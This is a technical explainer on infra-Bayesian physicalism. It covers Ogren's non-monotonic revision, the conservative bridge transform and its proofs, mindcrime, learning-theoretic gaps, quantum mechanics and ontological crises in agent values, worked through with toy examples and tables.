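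## Can the principle be removed by changing the mathematics?

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* already described the core of a repair, a "cheap way to escape monotonicity". The bridge transform allows many beliefs about which programs run. The agent could keep only the maximal ones, in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits, along with mixtures of these. Kosoy and Appel set the idea aside because a more informative hypothesis could then allow possibilities that a vaguer one excluded, and they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. They preferred to keep studying monotone agents, hoping to find a natural extension along the way.

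Kosoy came close to another part of the repair when a reader asked what the physical states were for if the agent drops them before calculating its loss. Kosoy answered that they help determine the prior, but wondered whether the theory could do without them. The agent might instead start from beliefs about pairs (y, α), provided the bridge transform left each belief unchanged.

Kosoy later combined these ideas in a forum comment, and Marcus Ogren wrote up the result with proofs in April 2025, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The revision still has the problem with refinement that discouraged Kosoy and Appel in 2021. It adds to their remark a definition of the beliefs a physicalist agent may hold, and a proof that the new construction always produces a belief that meets this definition.

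### Which beliefs are allowed

In the revised theory, the agent's beliefs are directly about pairs (y, α) of program outputs and manifest facts. A belief Θ is the same kind of set of contributions as before. (The original theory used Θ for joint beliefs about computations and physics, which the revision calls Ξ.) Θ is a computationalist hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. supp Θ ⊆ elΓ
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, χ · (s × id)∗Θ ⊆ Θ

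Condition 1 is the familiar requirement that the true y be in α.

Condition 2 applies the bridge transform's swap test to Θ itself, so Θ must contain whatever survives a swap. This means that if the agent thinks the physical world is compatible with some computational universe, it has to allow that this universe may be the true one.

This means the agent can't know a program's output unless the program runs. If nothing anywhere computes 7 × 9, a computationalist hypothesis that allows the answer 63 must also allow 16 and 42. The agent can't even be 90 percent sure of 63, because one of the functions s moves all the probability to 42. This is not so strange, because an agent that has worked out the answer has itself computed 7 × 9. Laying out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid would also count as computing it.

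The original theory's requirement can be written in the same terms. If we treat α as the physical state and apply the bridge transform to Θ, the old requirement was

pr Br(Θ) = Θ,

where pr drops the copy of α that plays the part of the physical state. The transform had to return exactly the beliefs it started with. By Ogren's Proposition 1, the new conditions are equivalent to condition 1 together with

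(id × diag)∗Θ ⊆ Br(Θ),

where diag makes the second copy of α. The beliefs in Θ now only have to be among those the transform allows. The transform may allow others, in which more programs run, and Θ needn't include them.

A belief meets the old requirement exactly when it meets the new one and also leaves open that any further computation might run. For the single program P, which outputs 0 or 1, the two requirements differ as follows.

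| Belief | Pairs (y, α) it allows | Old theory | New theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| P runs, output unknown | (0, {0}), (1, {1}) | Valid | Valid |
| P runs and outputs 0 | (0, {0}) | Valid | Valid |
| P may or may not run, output unknown | All four pairs | Valid | Valid |
| P does not run, output unknown | (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) | Invalid | Valid |
| P does not run, but would output 0 | (0, {0, 1}) | Invalid | Invalid |
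| P runs only if its output is 1 | (0, {0, 1}), (1, {1}) | Invalid | Invalid |

The change in the fourth row removes the monotonicity principle because it lets the agent be certain that a program does not run. The last two rows fail condition 2 because, in both, the agent thinks that P might not run and yet claims to know that P's output would then be 0.

### Programs that depend on other programs

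The last row of the table is a simple case of a general rule. If a program Q runs exactly when P outputs 0, could P fail to run?

Suppose that whether Q runs depends on P's output, but P does not run. Then α would contain universes where P outputs 0 and universes where it outputs 1. By condition 2, either could be the true one with the same α. But α determines whether Q runs, so Q would run in both cases or in neither, and would not depend on P. P therefore has to run. Ogren's Proposition 4 generalizes this argument.

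If P has more than two possible outputs, it may run only in part. Suppose it can output 0, 1 or 2. The physical world must determine whether the output is 0, because Q depends on that. If the output isn't 0, the physical world doesn't have to determine whether it is 1 or 2.

This rule affects how an agent pictures its own choices. If a machine starts Q when the agent decides to press a button, whether Q runs depends on the output of the agent's program. The agent's program must therefore run, whatever the agent decides.

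Kosoy gave a related consequence for logically equivalent programs, which always have the same output. Suppose P and Q are equivalent and the universe runs P, which outputs 0, but does not run Q. Then α contains a universe in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. By condition 2, that universe might be the true one, which contradicts their equivalence. So the universe runs either both programs or neither.

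### The conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs a way to turn a joint belief Ξ about computations and physics into a belief about α. The revised theory keeps the original bridge transform, now called the liberal bridge transform, as the starting point for a new one, the conservative bridge transform CBr.

The construction relies on the information order, which ranks contributions by how few computations run. Moving probability from a triple (y, α, x) to one with a larger α moves a contribution up the order, and so does adding probability. A contribution is maximal if no other contribution in the set is above it. The agent builds CBr(Ξ) as follows:

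1. Apply the liberal bridge transform to get Br(Ξ).
2. Keep only the maximal elements of Br(Ξ).
3. For each maximal element and each function s: Γ → Γ, carry out the swap from condition 2. Collect all the results. (One function leaves every y alone, so this collection includes the maximal elements themselves.)
4. Take the closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures of these contributions and the limits of sequences of them.
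5. Close downwards, by adding every contribution that results from removing some of the probability.

Most of the effect comes from step 2. The liberal transform lets Murphy make α smaller at will, and step 2 removes that freedom. Kosoy describes this as assuming that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

The 2021 remark did not include step 3. A swapped contribution always belongs to Br(Ξ), so some maximal element is at or above it. But that element may differ from the swapped contribution in which programs run, and then mixing maximal elements and removing probability might never produce the swapped contribution. The result could then fail condition 2, so step 3 adds the swapped contributions directly.

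The word "downwards" in step 5 refers only to removing probability, not to the information order. If this step also let Murphy move probability to a smaller α, every program could run again and the monotonicity principle would return.

For many hypotheses, one can find the answer without going through the steps. Suppose Ξ only lists which combinations of computational universe and physical state are possible, without giving probabilities. Then for each physical state x, the conservative transform makes α the set of all computational universes that Ξ lists with x. The liberal transform would also allow every smaller α that contains the true y.

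Suppose a screen, connected by a wire, always shows P's output. The list pairs "screen shows 0" only with output 0, so α is {0} and P runs. If the wire is cut, the screen is blank whatever P would output. The list pairs the blank screen with both outputs, so α is {0, 1} and P does not run. An agent that loses 10 if P runs has a worst-case loss of 10 with the wire intact and 0 with it cut, so it now has a reason to cut the wire.

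### What Ogren proves about it

The main result, Proposition 2, is that dropping the physical states from CBr(Ξ) always leaves the agent with a computationalist hypothesis. The proof first checks that the collection from step 3 meets both conditions, then that mixing, taking limits and removing probability preserve them.

Proposition 3 shows that the transform is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Suppose the α of a computationalist hypothesis Θ is treated as the physical state. The transform calculates a new α from this state, and the new α cannot contain a universe that the old one excludes. If it did, swapping to that universe would produce a pair that violates condition 1. The largest possible new α is therefore the old α, and because the transform keeps only maximal elements, it returns Θ.

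This is as one would hope, since α is supposed to be a complete record of what the physical world determines about computation. It also means that every computationalist hypothesis is the transform of some Ξ, because one can always use α as the physical state. Every valid belief can therefore be obtained this way, including the belief that a particular program does not run.

The remaining results concern combining beliefs:

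- The intersection of any number of computationalist hypotheses is a computationalist hypothesis. An agent that learns from one source that S does not run, and from another that H does, can put the two together.
- The convex hull of two computationalist hypotheses is one as well. This represents an agent that thinks either might be right but gives them no probabilities.
- So is a mixture with fixed weights, such as 30 percent of one hypothesis and 70 percent of another. The agent needs this because it has a prior over its hypotheses.

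The proofs are short. For example, a swap treats each part of a mixture separately, so if both parts pass the test, the mixture does too. Ogren calls these results unsurprising and regards them as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

They are weaker evidence for the conservative transform in particular. The liberal transform also produces computationalist hypotheses, because a belief that leaves open whether each program runs meets both conditions. The choice between the two transforms therefore depends on whether one accepts that programs don't run without a reason. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which might support the conservative transform or lead to a better one.

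### The switch that starts two lives

The agent described earlier has a switch that starts both S, a life of suffering, and H, a happy one. Under the original theory, it turned the switch on, even though its loss is 3 if neither life runs and 10 if both do.

The new transform requires a third program, the agent itself, which outputs "on" or "off". Suppose S and H each output one bit, so the three programs give eight computational universes. If the agent outputs "on", the machine runs both S and H, and the physical state records their outputs. If it outputs "off", the machine stays idle, and nothing else in the universe depends on S or H.

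The hypothesis pairs the idle machine with four computational universes. The agent outputs "off" in all four, but each combination of outputs for S and H appears once. So α contains these four, and the agent runs but S and H do not. If the machine is on, the physical state is compatible with only one computational universe, and all three programs run.

With separate switches for the two programs, the agent would have four options.

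| What the agent starts | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 3 |
| Only S | 13 | 13 |
| Only H | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The new worst-case losses equal the agent's original losses. With a single switch for both programs, the agent leaves the switch off, because a loss of 3 is less than a loss of 10. If both programs are already running and it can stop S, it does, which lowers its loss from 10 to 0. It also refuses the machine that would almost certainly run only S, which the monotone agent was willing to use.

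The agent can still allow for hidden computations. It might give a 1 percent probability to a second hypothesis, in which S is already running somewhere whatever the agent does. Its expected loss from leaving the single switch off is then 3.1, as it would be for a Bayesian who gave that hypothesis the same probability.

Matolcsi's ice cream deal also turns out differently. A hypothesis now rules out hidden torments unless something in it depends on them, and under any hypothesis that rules them out, the agent counts the new victim's suffering in full. The agent could still accept the deal if it were nearly certain that the same torment was already running elsewhere, because the number of copies makes no difference in the theory.

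### Values the agent can now have

Any loss function on elΓ can now affect what the agent does, so the theory no longer excludes whole classes of preference. An agent can consider a green room worse than no experience. It can accept the procreation asymmetry by adding 10 to its loss for the miserable child and subtracting nothing for the happy one. A patient who has had one good day and expects agony the next can prefer to die before the second day begins.

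Two agents can also have exactly opposite interests. Under the monotonicity principle, they could not have opposite preferences about which programs should run, because an extra computation that lowered one agent's loss would have to raise the other's, which the principle forbids. Kosoy had pointed out that this was a problem for debate, a proposed AI safety method in which two AIs argue against each other and one wins only if the other loses.

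The revision also allows many more ways of combining the interests of several copies, including the average, highest and total loss, all of which the principle ruled out.

But some of them have other faults, such as giving an agent a reason to end copies. If two copies have losses of 0.2 and 0.7, an agent that minimises the average can lower it from 0.45 to 0.2 by ending the worse-off copy, even if that copy would much rather live. An agent that minimises the total can lower it to zero by ending both.

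A more reasonable rule might choose a neutral level, say 0.5, at which a life is neither better nor worse than nothing. The agent could start from a loss of 5 when it has no copies, and add each copy's loss minus 0.5. (Starting from 5 just keeps the total from becoming negative, as long as there are no more than ten copies.)

| Copies | Calculation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5.0 |
| One at 0.2 | 5 − 0.3 | 4.7 |
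| One at 0.2, one at 0.7 | 5 − 0.3 + 0.2 | 4.9 |
| As above, plus one at 1.0 | 5 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 | 5.4 |

This agent is glad to exist at 0.2 and refuses to create the copy in torment. It would still rather end the copy at 0.7, but only because 0.7 is worse than the level it treats as neutral. The mathematics does not determine where that level should be, which is an old question in population ethics.

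### Mindcrime

Mindcrime is the harm an AI might do to people it simulates while planning. A standard Cartesian agent has no reason to avoid it, because the agent's loss depends only on its actions and observations, not on what happens inside its planning.

Where a computation runs makes no difference to a physicalist agent. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists a human brain, a supercomputer under Siberia and the agent's own mind as equivalent places to run one. If the agent's loss counts a person's suffering, it also counts the same suffering in a simulation the agent runs while thinking.

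Suppose an AI is planning an evacuation and needs to predict how a terrified resident would react. It can guess, use a rule of thumb, or simulate the resident in full. Better predictions reduce the harm to real people, but the full simulation contains suffering that adds 10 to the loss. That suffering is a reason to avoid the simulation only under the revision.

| How the AI plans | Harm to real people | Suffering in the simulation | Worst-case loss, conservative transform | Worst-case loss, liberal transform |
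|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 4 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Rule of thumb | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Full simulation | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the conservative transform, the AI uses the rule of thumb. With the liberal transform, Murphy supposes that the simulated resident is already suffering somewhere, so running the simulation adds no loss, and the AI runs it to get better predictions. The original theory did not protect against mindcrime, even if the AI's designers had written a loss function that penalized it.

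The protection also depends on how the designers describe the simulated person. In this theory, a program runs if the physical world determines its output, by any means. Suppose the resident's program outputs only "left" or "right", depending on which exit the resident would choose. Using a rule of thumb that predicted the choice with certainty would determine the output, so it would count as running the program. The AI would then avoid a harmless calculation as if it were torture.

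The output therefore has to be much more detailed. Ogren's example is a program that gives the mathematically precise response of someone's neurons to a particular experience. A rule of thumb may show that the experience would be unpleasant, which removes some elements from α, but it doesn't determine the exact response. The loss function then has to specify how bad it is to settle only some of these facts.

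The AI might also become too cautious to learn. It may be unable to tell in advance which calculations would amount to a suffering person, and so refuse to do many that it needs. Ogren suggests that the theory might have to tolerate a little mindcrime, for instance by making the AI indifferent to any that takes place on a single trusted computer. This would keep the AI from spreading such simulations across the world. But if the AI does its planning on that computer, the exemption covers the simulations that raised the worry.

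## What does removing the principle cost?

The conservative bridge transform lets an agent be certain that a program does not run, but the agent can reach that certainty just by knowing less about the outputs of programs or describing the physical world more roughly. Either change may lead it to conclude that fewer programs run. Under the original transform, new information could narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs run but never widen them. The conservative transform lacks that property, both when the agent's beliefs become narrower (Proposition 2.9) and when its description of the world becomes more detailed (Proposition 2.10).

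### How ignorance turns into confidence

Ogren gives a small counterexample to Proposition 2.9. It has one program, which outputs 1 or 2, so Γ = {1, 2}. The physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing allows every contribution over the two outputs. The physical state is then compatible with both outputs, so the conservative transform makes α the whole of {1, 2}, which means the agent is certain that the program does not run.

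Now suppose the agent narrows its belief to output 1. The physical state is compatible only with that output, so α is {1} and the program certainly runs. The agent has only ruled something out, yet it now accepts a possibility it previously rejected. If it loses 10 when the program runs, its worst-case loss has gone from 0 to 10.

The second conclusion is defensible, because in the revised theory an agent can't know an output unless something computes it. The first is harder to defend. As Ogren points out, the liberal transform treats total ignorance as allowing every combination of computation and physics. The conservative transform turns the same ignorance into a confident claim that computation and physics are unconnected.

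The problem also arises when the agent knows there is a connection. Suppose a screen shows P's output either correctly or reversed, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. The universe runs P in either case, because the reading determines the output. But if the agent puts both cases into one hypothesis, each reading is compatible with each output, so the conservative transform implies that P certainly does not run. Kosoy and Appel used the same two cases in 2021 to show that mixing hypotheses can lose information.

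The agent can avoid this mistake by applying the transform to each case separately and then combining the results, or by including the screen's wiring in its physical description. But its conclusion then depends on how it happened to divide its uncertainty into hypotheses. Under the liberal transform, putting the two cases together makes the belief vaguer but not wrong.

### How a finer description adds programs

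Proposition 2.10 fails in a similar way. Suppose a computer's screen is always blank, but one of its memory cells holds P's output. The agent can describe this computer with or without the cell.

| Description | Possible pairs of output and physical state | α | Does P run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | (0, blank), (1, blank) | {0, 1} | No |
| Screen and cell | (0, blank with 0 in the cell), (1, blank with 1 in the cell) | {0} or {1} | Yes |

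The agent believes that P runs if it applies the conservative transform to the detailed description and then forgets the cell, but believes that P does not run if it forgets the cell before applying the transform. Proposition 2.10 would require the second belief to include everything in the first, but the two share only the contribution with zero total probability.

When a hypothesis lists possible combinations without giving them probabilities, the error always goes in the same direction. A rough physical state groups several detailed ones, and its α is the union of theirs. Each detailed state's α is therefore no larger than the rough state's, so more detail can add to the programs counted as running but never remove any.

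Probabilities don't remove the problem. For the noisy screen described earlier, the conservative transform puts the probability that P runs at 0.7, and including the memory cell raises it to 1. Here are the worst-case losses for the agent that wants P to run and the agent that doesn't, each of which has 10 at stake.

| Description | Wants P to run, either transform | Wants P not to run, liberal | Wants P not to run, conservative |
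|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Blank screen and cell | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Noisy screen only | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Noisy screen and cell | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, a more detailed description gives a worse guarantee. An agent that chose descriptions by their guarantees would therefore prefer not to know what was inside the computer.

The agent that wants P to run has the same losses under both transforms, and extra detail can lower them but not raise them. The same is true of any non-negative loss function that obeys the monotonicity principle. The worst case for such a loss has as few programs running as the hypothesis permits, and the conservative transform keeps exactly those cases. The failure of refinement therefore harms only agents whose values the original theory excluded.

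No other transform could avoid this cost entirely. Kosoy and Appel had noticed a tension between ruling programs out and letting finer detail narrow the agent's beliefs, and the memory cell shows how strict it is. We can add a cell that records P's output to any hypothesis. A transform that counts recorded outputs as running programs must then conclude that P runs. If the transform also satisfies Proposition 2.10, then after the agent forgets the cell, it must still allow that P runs. But forgetting the cell gives back the original hypothesis, which could have been anything, so such a transform can never rule out any program.

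This limits the axiomatic characterisation that Ogren suggests, which would be a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. The list can't include Proposition 2.10 if it also requires that recorded outputs count and that some programs can be ruled out.

A weaker requirement might replace the principle. Under it, adding a detail to a description, such as the temperature of a screen, would have to make no difference when that detail depends on programs only through what the description already includes. The conservative transform meets this requirement, at least for hypotheses that list possibilities without probabilities.

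Axioms might also settle whether the swap test in both transforms should use every function from Γ to Γ. Some of these functions scramble the outputs of many separate programs in ways that have no obvious meaning. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that the choice to use them all "doesn't feel fully principled as of now" and suggests that its results might survive a different definition.

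### Two assumptions about the unknown

Kosoy illustrates the stakes with an example of suffering hidden below the level of quantum fields. If a hypothesis describes the world in terms of quantum fields and nothing in it depends on S, the life of suffering, then S might still be running under the liberal transform but is not running under the conservative one. If physicists later found a deeper level of structure that encoded S, the conservative transform would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion.

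The conservative assumption is still closer to how people ordinarily reason. Physicists don't suppose that every quark contains a person merely because nobody has looked inside one. The agent can still weigh hidden suffering by how plausible it is, giving a hidden S some probability, and a simplicity prior suggests how much. If a world with S hidden in it takes 20 more bits to describe, it is about a millionth as probable as the same world without S. If S adds 10 to the loss, the possibility of a hidden S adds about 0.00001 to the expected loss.

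The liberal assumption is in practice the stronger of the two, though it sounds more modest. It is only the assumption that S might be running, but the worst-case rule makes the agent act as if S were certainly running.

The conservative assumption is most dangerous when the agent's choices affect the computations it has left out. The AI planning the evacuation, for example, might have a forecasting subroutine that it knows only by its answers, "left" or "right". The subroutine simulates a terrified resident in full, which adds 10 to the loss. A description that includes only the answers does not determine the resident's detailed response, so the AI does not count the resident's suffering. If the forecasts are perfect, it expects a loss of 0 from the subroutine and prefers it to the rule of thumb, which has a loss of 2.

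The revised theory therefore protects against mindcrime only where the AI's hypotheses are detailed enough. Engineers can inspect a subroutine, unlike the inside of a quark, but someone has to make sure that the AI considers what might be happening in the subroutine.

### What an agent can never learn

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflected a fact about learning that remains true after the repair. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one is not. It needs to find only one thing that depends on the program's output to learn that the program runs, but it would have to check the whole universe at every level of detail to rule that out. Even if it finds that a particular computer is switched off, the program could be running elsewhere.

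Kosoy concludes that this limits the "frequentist guarantees" one can expect. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. A frequentist guarantee bounds the regret whichever hypothesis is true, while a Bayesian guarantee bounds only the average regret, weighted by the prior.

The switch that starts both S and H illustrates the difference. As before, the agent's loss is 3 if neither program runs, S adds 10, and H subtracts 3. In a clean world, S runs only if the agent starts it. In a tainted world, S is already running where nobody can observe it.

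| World | Loss with switch off | Loss with switch on | Regret if off | Regret if on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Tainted | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The agent's observations are the same in both worlds. If it turns the switch on with probability q, its expected regret is 7q in a clean world and 3(1 − q) in a tainted one. Setting q = 0.3 minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then 2.1 in either world. If the agent faced a new switch with two new lives every day, experience would not help, and under any policy its average regret would be at least 2.1 in one of the two worlds.

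A Bayesian guarantee is still possible. If the agent gives the tainted world a 1 percent probability, it leaves the switch off, and its average regret is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

Under the liberal transform, the agent turns the switch on, as before, and gets a loss of 10 in both worlds. This guarantee is reliable but poor, because the agent could have had a loss of 3 in a clean world. The conservative transform gives a better figure, but the agent cannot find out whether it is correct.

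### The missing regret bounds

Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds for physicalist agents in 2021, but Kosoy told Filan that their ideas should lead to at least some very simple ones. If an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in while sacrificing almost nothing, it should do about as well as if it had known the answer all along. The same should hold for a useful computation that the agent can run without sacrificing anything.

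Both assumptions are harder to satisfy without the monotonicity principle. No experiment can show that a world is clean, and running a computation isn't harmless if it amounts to making someone suffer. With a monotone loss function, running a computation could waste resources, but the computation itself could never make things worse.

In April 2025, Ogren called the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole in IBP. Researchers need to define a kind of physicalist regret that an agent can reduce by learning, and then prove bounds on it. Ogren considers such bounds essential for proving that an agent is safe and aligned.

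Infra-Bayesian learning theory has made more progress with Cartesian agents. In the year after IBP appeared, Kosoy worked mostly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and observes the results. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) is also about bandit problems.

Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. In it, the agent learns about mathematics but not about physics. An agent can't in general learn physics by trial and error, because some errors are irreversible. But it can run as many computational experiments as it likes, provided it ignores their side effects. The proposed agent has three parts:

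- The simulator runs computations on request.
- The learner chooses which computations to run and, when training ends, writes a program.
- The controller runs that program in the outside world.

In simplified notation, the agent learns a mathematical hypothesis Θ if

Σ L(τ) ≤ Σ [L*(τ) + E(τ) · ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over all training lengths τ below N. L(τ) is the agent's worst-case expected loss if training lasts τ steps. L*(τ) is the lowest loss it could have achieved by behaving differently at that training length. E(τ) is the highest probability that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed its policy up to that point. The regret term ε has to shrink to zero as N grows.

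The definition doesn't require a monotone loss function. It also avoids the problem of the clean and tainted worlds, because the agent never has to learn which one it is in. A fixed prior about physics, given the mathematical facts, determines each world's weight. As the agent learns more mathematics, its plan gets closer to the best one under that prior. If the prior gives the wrong weight to hidden suffering, learning will not correct the error.

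Ignoring side effects also means losing, during training, one of the main benefits of removing the monotonicity principle, because Kosoy explicitly includes mindcrime among the side effects that the agent ignores in the simulator. This is much like Ogren's exemption for a single trusted computer. Kosoy also proposed the definition without an algorithm that satisfies it, so it is a target for future proofs.

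### The account of quantum mechanics

Kosoy regards the interpretation of quantum mechanics as an important test of IBP, and the existing account uses the original transform. Quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of any single measurement's results through the Born rule, but it gives no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore supposes that every possible measurement has a result, with the usual probabilities, and leaves the correlations between the results to Knightian uncertainty. Different copies of the agent have seen different results, and the bridge transform determines which copies run.

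As Kosoy explained to Filan, the monotonicity principle makes the worst case the one with the fewest computations. Murphy therefore chooses correlations under which the fewest copies of the agent exist. In 2022, Kosoy expected this to leave only one copy unless somebody performed a strange experiment on the agent itself.

The finished account is closer to the many-worlds interpretation, in which different results occur in different branches of the universe. Suppose an agent measures a qubit, a quantum system with two possible results, each with a probability of one half. In the Copenhagen interpretation, only one result occurs, so the probability that no copy of the agent sees 0 is one half. IBP gives one half as an upper limit on this probability if the physical description includes only the agent's memory.

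But another possible measurement, on the agent and the qubit together, has probabilities that depend on what the agent would do after seeing 0. Including it lowers the limit to one third. By symmetry, the probability that no copy sees 1 is also at most one third. Both copies therefore exist with probability at least one third. Unlike in the usual many-worlds interpretation, some branches may not exist.

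Here too, a finer description reveals more running programs, and the theory relies on Proposition 2.10. Because there are infinitely many possible measurements, the account starts with the agent's beliefs for each finite set of them and keeps only the contributions that belong to all these beliefs. This makes sense under the original transform because adding measurements can only narrow a belief.

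The same procedure fails under the conservative transform. The transform implies that no copy of the agent runs if a set contains no measurement that depends on the agent's behaviour, but that some copy runs if the set includes the agent's memory. The only contribution these beliefs share is the one with zero total probability. If the agent kept only that contribution, every policy would have an expected loss of zero.

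However, the main calculations should still hold for any single finite set of measurements. They concern the highest probability that certain copies do not run, or the worst case of a monotone loss function. In both cases Murphy wants as few computations as possible, so the two transforms give the same answer. The revised theory needs a new way to go from finite sets to all possible measurements. One could try adding measurements one at a time, but someone would have to prove that the agent's beliefs converge and don't depend on the order.

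In a later review posted beneath *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called the result a milestone but said it still "needs to be rechecked for the non-monotonic version of the framework." Nobody appears to have published that check.

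## Why should value attach to computations rather than to physical things?

Under either bridge transform, the agent drops the physical states before it calculates its loss. Removing the monotonicity principle lets the agent object to some programs, but it still can't care about anything except programs and their outputs. This seems wrong for many things people value. For example, someone who wants to save a forest usually wants the trees themselves to survive, rather than a calculation of how they would grow.

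### Goals that depend on a theory of physics

An agent has to define its goals using some set of concepts, and a better theory of the world may not include those concepts. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) described an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer know which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects in an agent's model of the world.

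The agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of its observations, as AIXI does, because observations stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for this, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal instead. Suppose U gives a utility to every state of the old model, and a map φ matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one. The utility of a new state x is then U(φ(x)). If φ matches x with several old states, each with some probability, the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A computer search looks for φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, that together let each model best predict the other's behaviour.

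De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions, but it actually has five. The search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope. Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.503.

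Kosoy and Appel considered a similar map, from each hypothesis's physical states to one fixed ontology of value. They rejected it because it is a bridge rule, with the same faults as the rule that connects physics to a camera. For instance, a hypothesis could include, with little added complexity, a law that the fine-structure constant doubles when all paperclips are red. A hostile superintelligence could also shorten the map by encoding a picture of our world in the microscopic details of its own world.

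This argument works against maps that each hypothesis can choose for itself. De Blanc's φ instead comes from a fixed procedure that calculates it from the two models, so φ need not lengthen a hypothesis. But de Blanc admitted that the procedure was ad hoc and impractical for large models. The procedure also compares models partly by how they connect the agent's actions to its observations, so it keeps the Cartesian boundary.

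The bridge transform is a fixed procedure too, and it doesn't need the boundary, so the agent can use it to look for computations in any physical hypothesis without a separate set of instructions. This is the best reason for attaching value to computations, but it is a reason of convenience and doesn't show that a forest matters only because of the computations it carries out. Kosoy has told a reader that IBP solves the problem by asserting that elΓ is the correct ontology.

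### An agent that wants diamonds

Kosoy and Appel explained how a physicalist agent could still want something physical, such as diamonds. Its designers first choose a theory of physics in which diamond can be defined. They might use classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or use quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may apply to the same things in our universe but different things in another. Kosoy and Appel thought neither definition was the right one.

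The designers then treat the theory like a cellular automaton, with a program that calculates each state of the world from earlier ones. A history counts as real if the universe runs this calculation from the history's starting point. The agent's loss depends on how much diamond the history contains. If several histories are real, the agent's loss is the lowest among them, as in the toy model of an AI that has learned its user's losses.

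Suppose the loss is one minus the share of a region's carbon that is diamond. The share is 10 percent, so the loss is 0.9. With a high-pressure press, the agent could raise the share to 15 percent and lower the loss to 0.85. But it could instead simulate the region from a starting point where all the carbon is diamond, for a loss of 0. If its computer can simulate only half of the carbon, the agent assumes that the other half contains no diamond, and the loss is 0.5. This is still lower than 0.85, so the agent builds the computer instead of making real diamonds.

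The choice of theory can also bring back the ontological crisis. Kosoy and Appel noted that the computations the universe runs may not include the ones that matter for diamond. If the designers chose classical physics and the world is quantum, real carbon follows the classical program only approximately and may not determine its exact outputs, while a computer running the program does. The agent might then count simulated diamonds and ignore real ones. The designers could make the program's outputs less precise, but they would have to know in advance how much less.

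Kosoy and Appel left open what to do if the chosen theory is stochastic, meaning that it gives only probabilities for what happens next. A program with a fixed input has one output, so it can't represent such a theory directly. If the input included a string of random numbers, each string would produce one history, but the agent could then choose the string whose history it valued most. A simulated history in which loose carbon became diamond through a one-in-a-trillion accident would count as much as a typical one. The agent would need some way to weight histories by their probability.

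### Which physics is fundamental

Filan asked Kosoy about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss function can't distinguish them. If each world runs the same quantum and classical programs, both correspond to the same pair (y, α), which is the loss function's only input.

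Filan also described a person who wants particles arranged in the shape of chairs if the world is classical, but in the shape of sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that a physicalist agent in some sense can't have this preference, because it must hold that there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it.

The agent can come close, though, if its loss depends on which kind of physics the universe runs.

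| Physics that the universe runs | Loss with chairs | Loss with sofas |
|---|---|---|
| Classical only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Quantum only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both, under the monotonicity principle | At most 0.2 | At most 0.2 |

Filan's person would want sofas in world A and chairs in world B, but the agent has to want the same thing in both because the last row applies to both. Strangely, under the monotonicity principle, if the agent lives in a classical world with sofas, it can also lower its loss from 0.8 to at most 0.2 by simulating quantum physics, without buying any chairs. The revised theory allows other numbers in the last row, but they still have to be the same for A and B.

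Kosoy suggested that this indifference might be liberating. Even if we are all a simulation running inside quantum strings, it is hard to see why that should change how much anyone likes trees or happy people. This is persuasive for discoveries about what things are made of. If physicists found that electrons were made of something unexpected, few parents would love their children less. But a physicalist agent must also be indifferent to exchanging a tree for a simulation of it, and agreeing to that exchange is different from learning what the tree is made of.

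### A paperclip, a person and a landscape

The philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind, pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Similarly, a simulated paperclip doesn't hold real paper together. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run simulations of worlds with many paperclips. Such an agent wouldn't help an office that needed real paperclips, unless the agent's loss function also covered the office and its papers.

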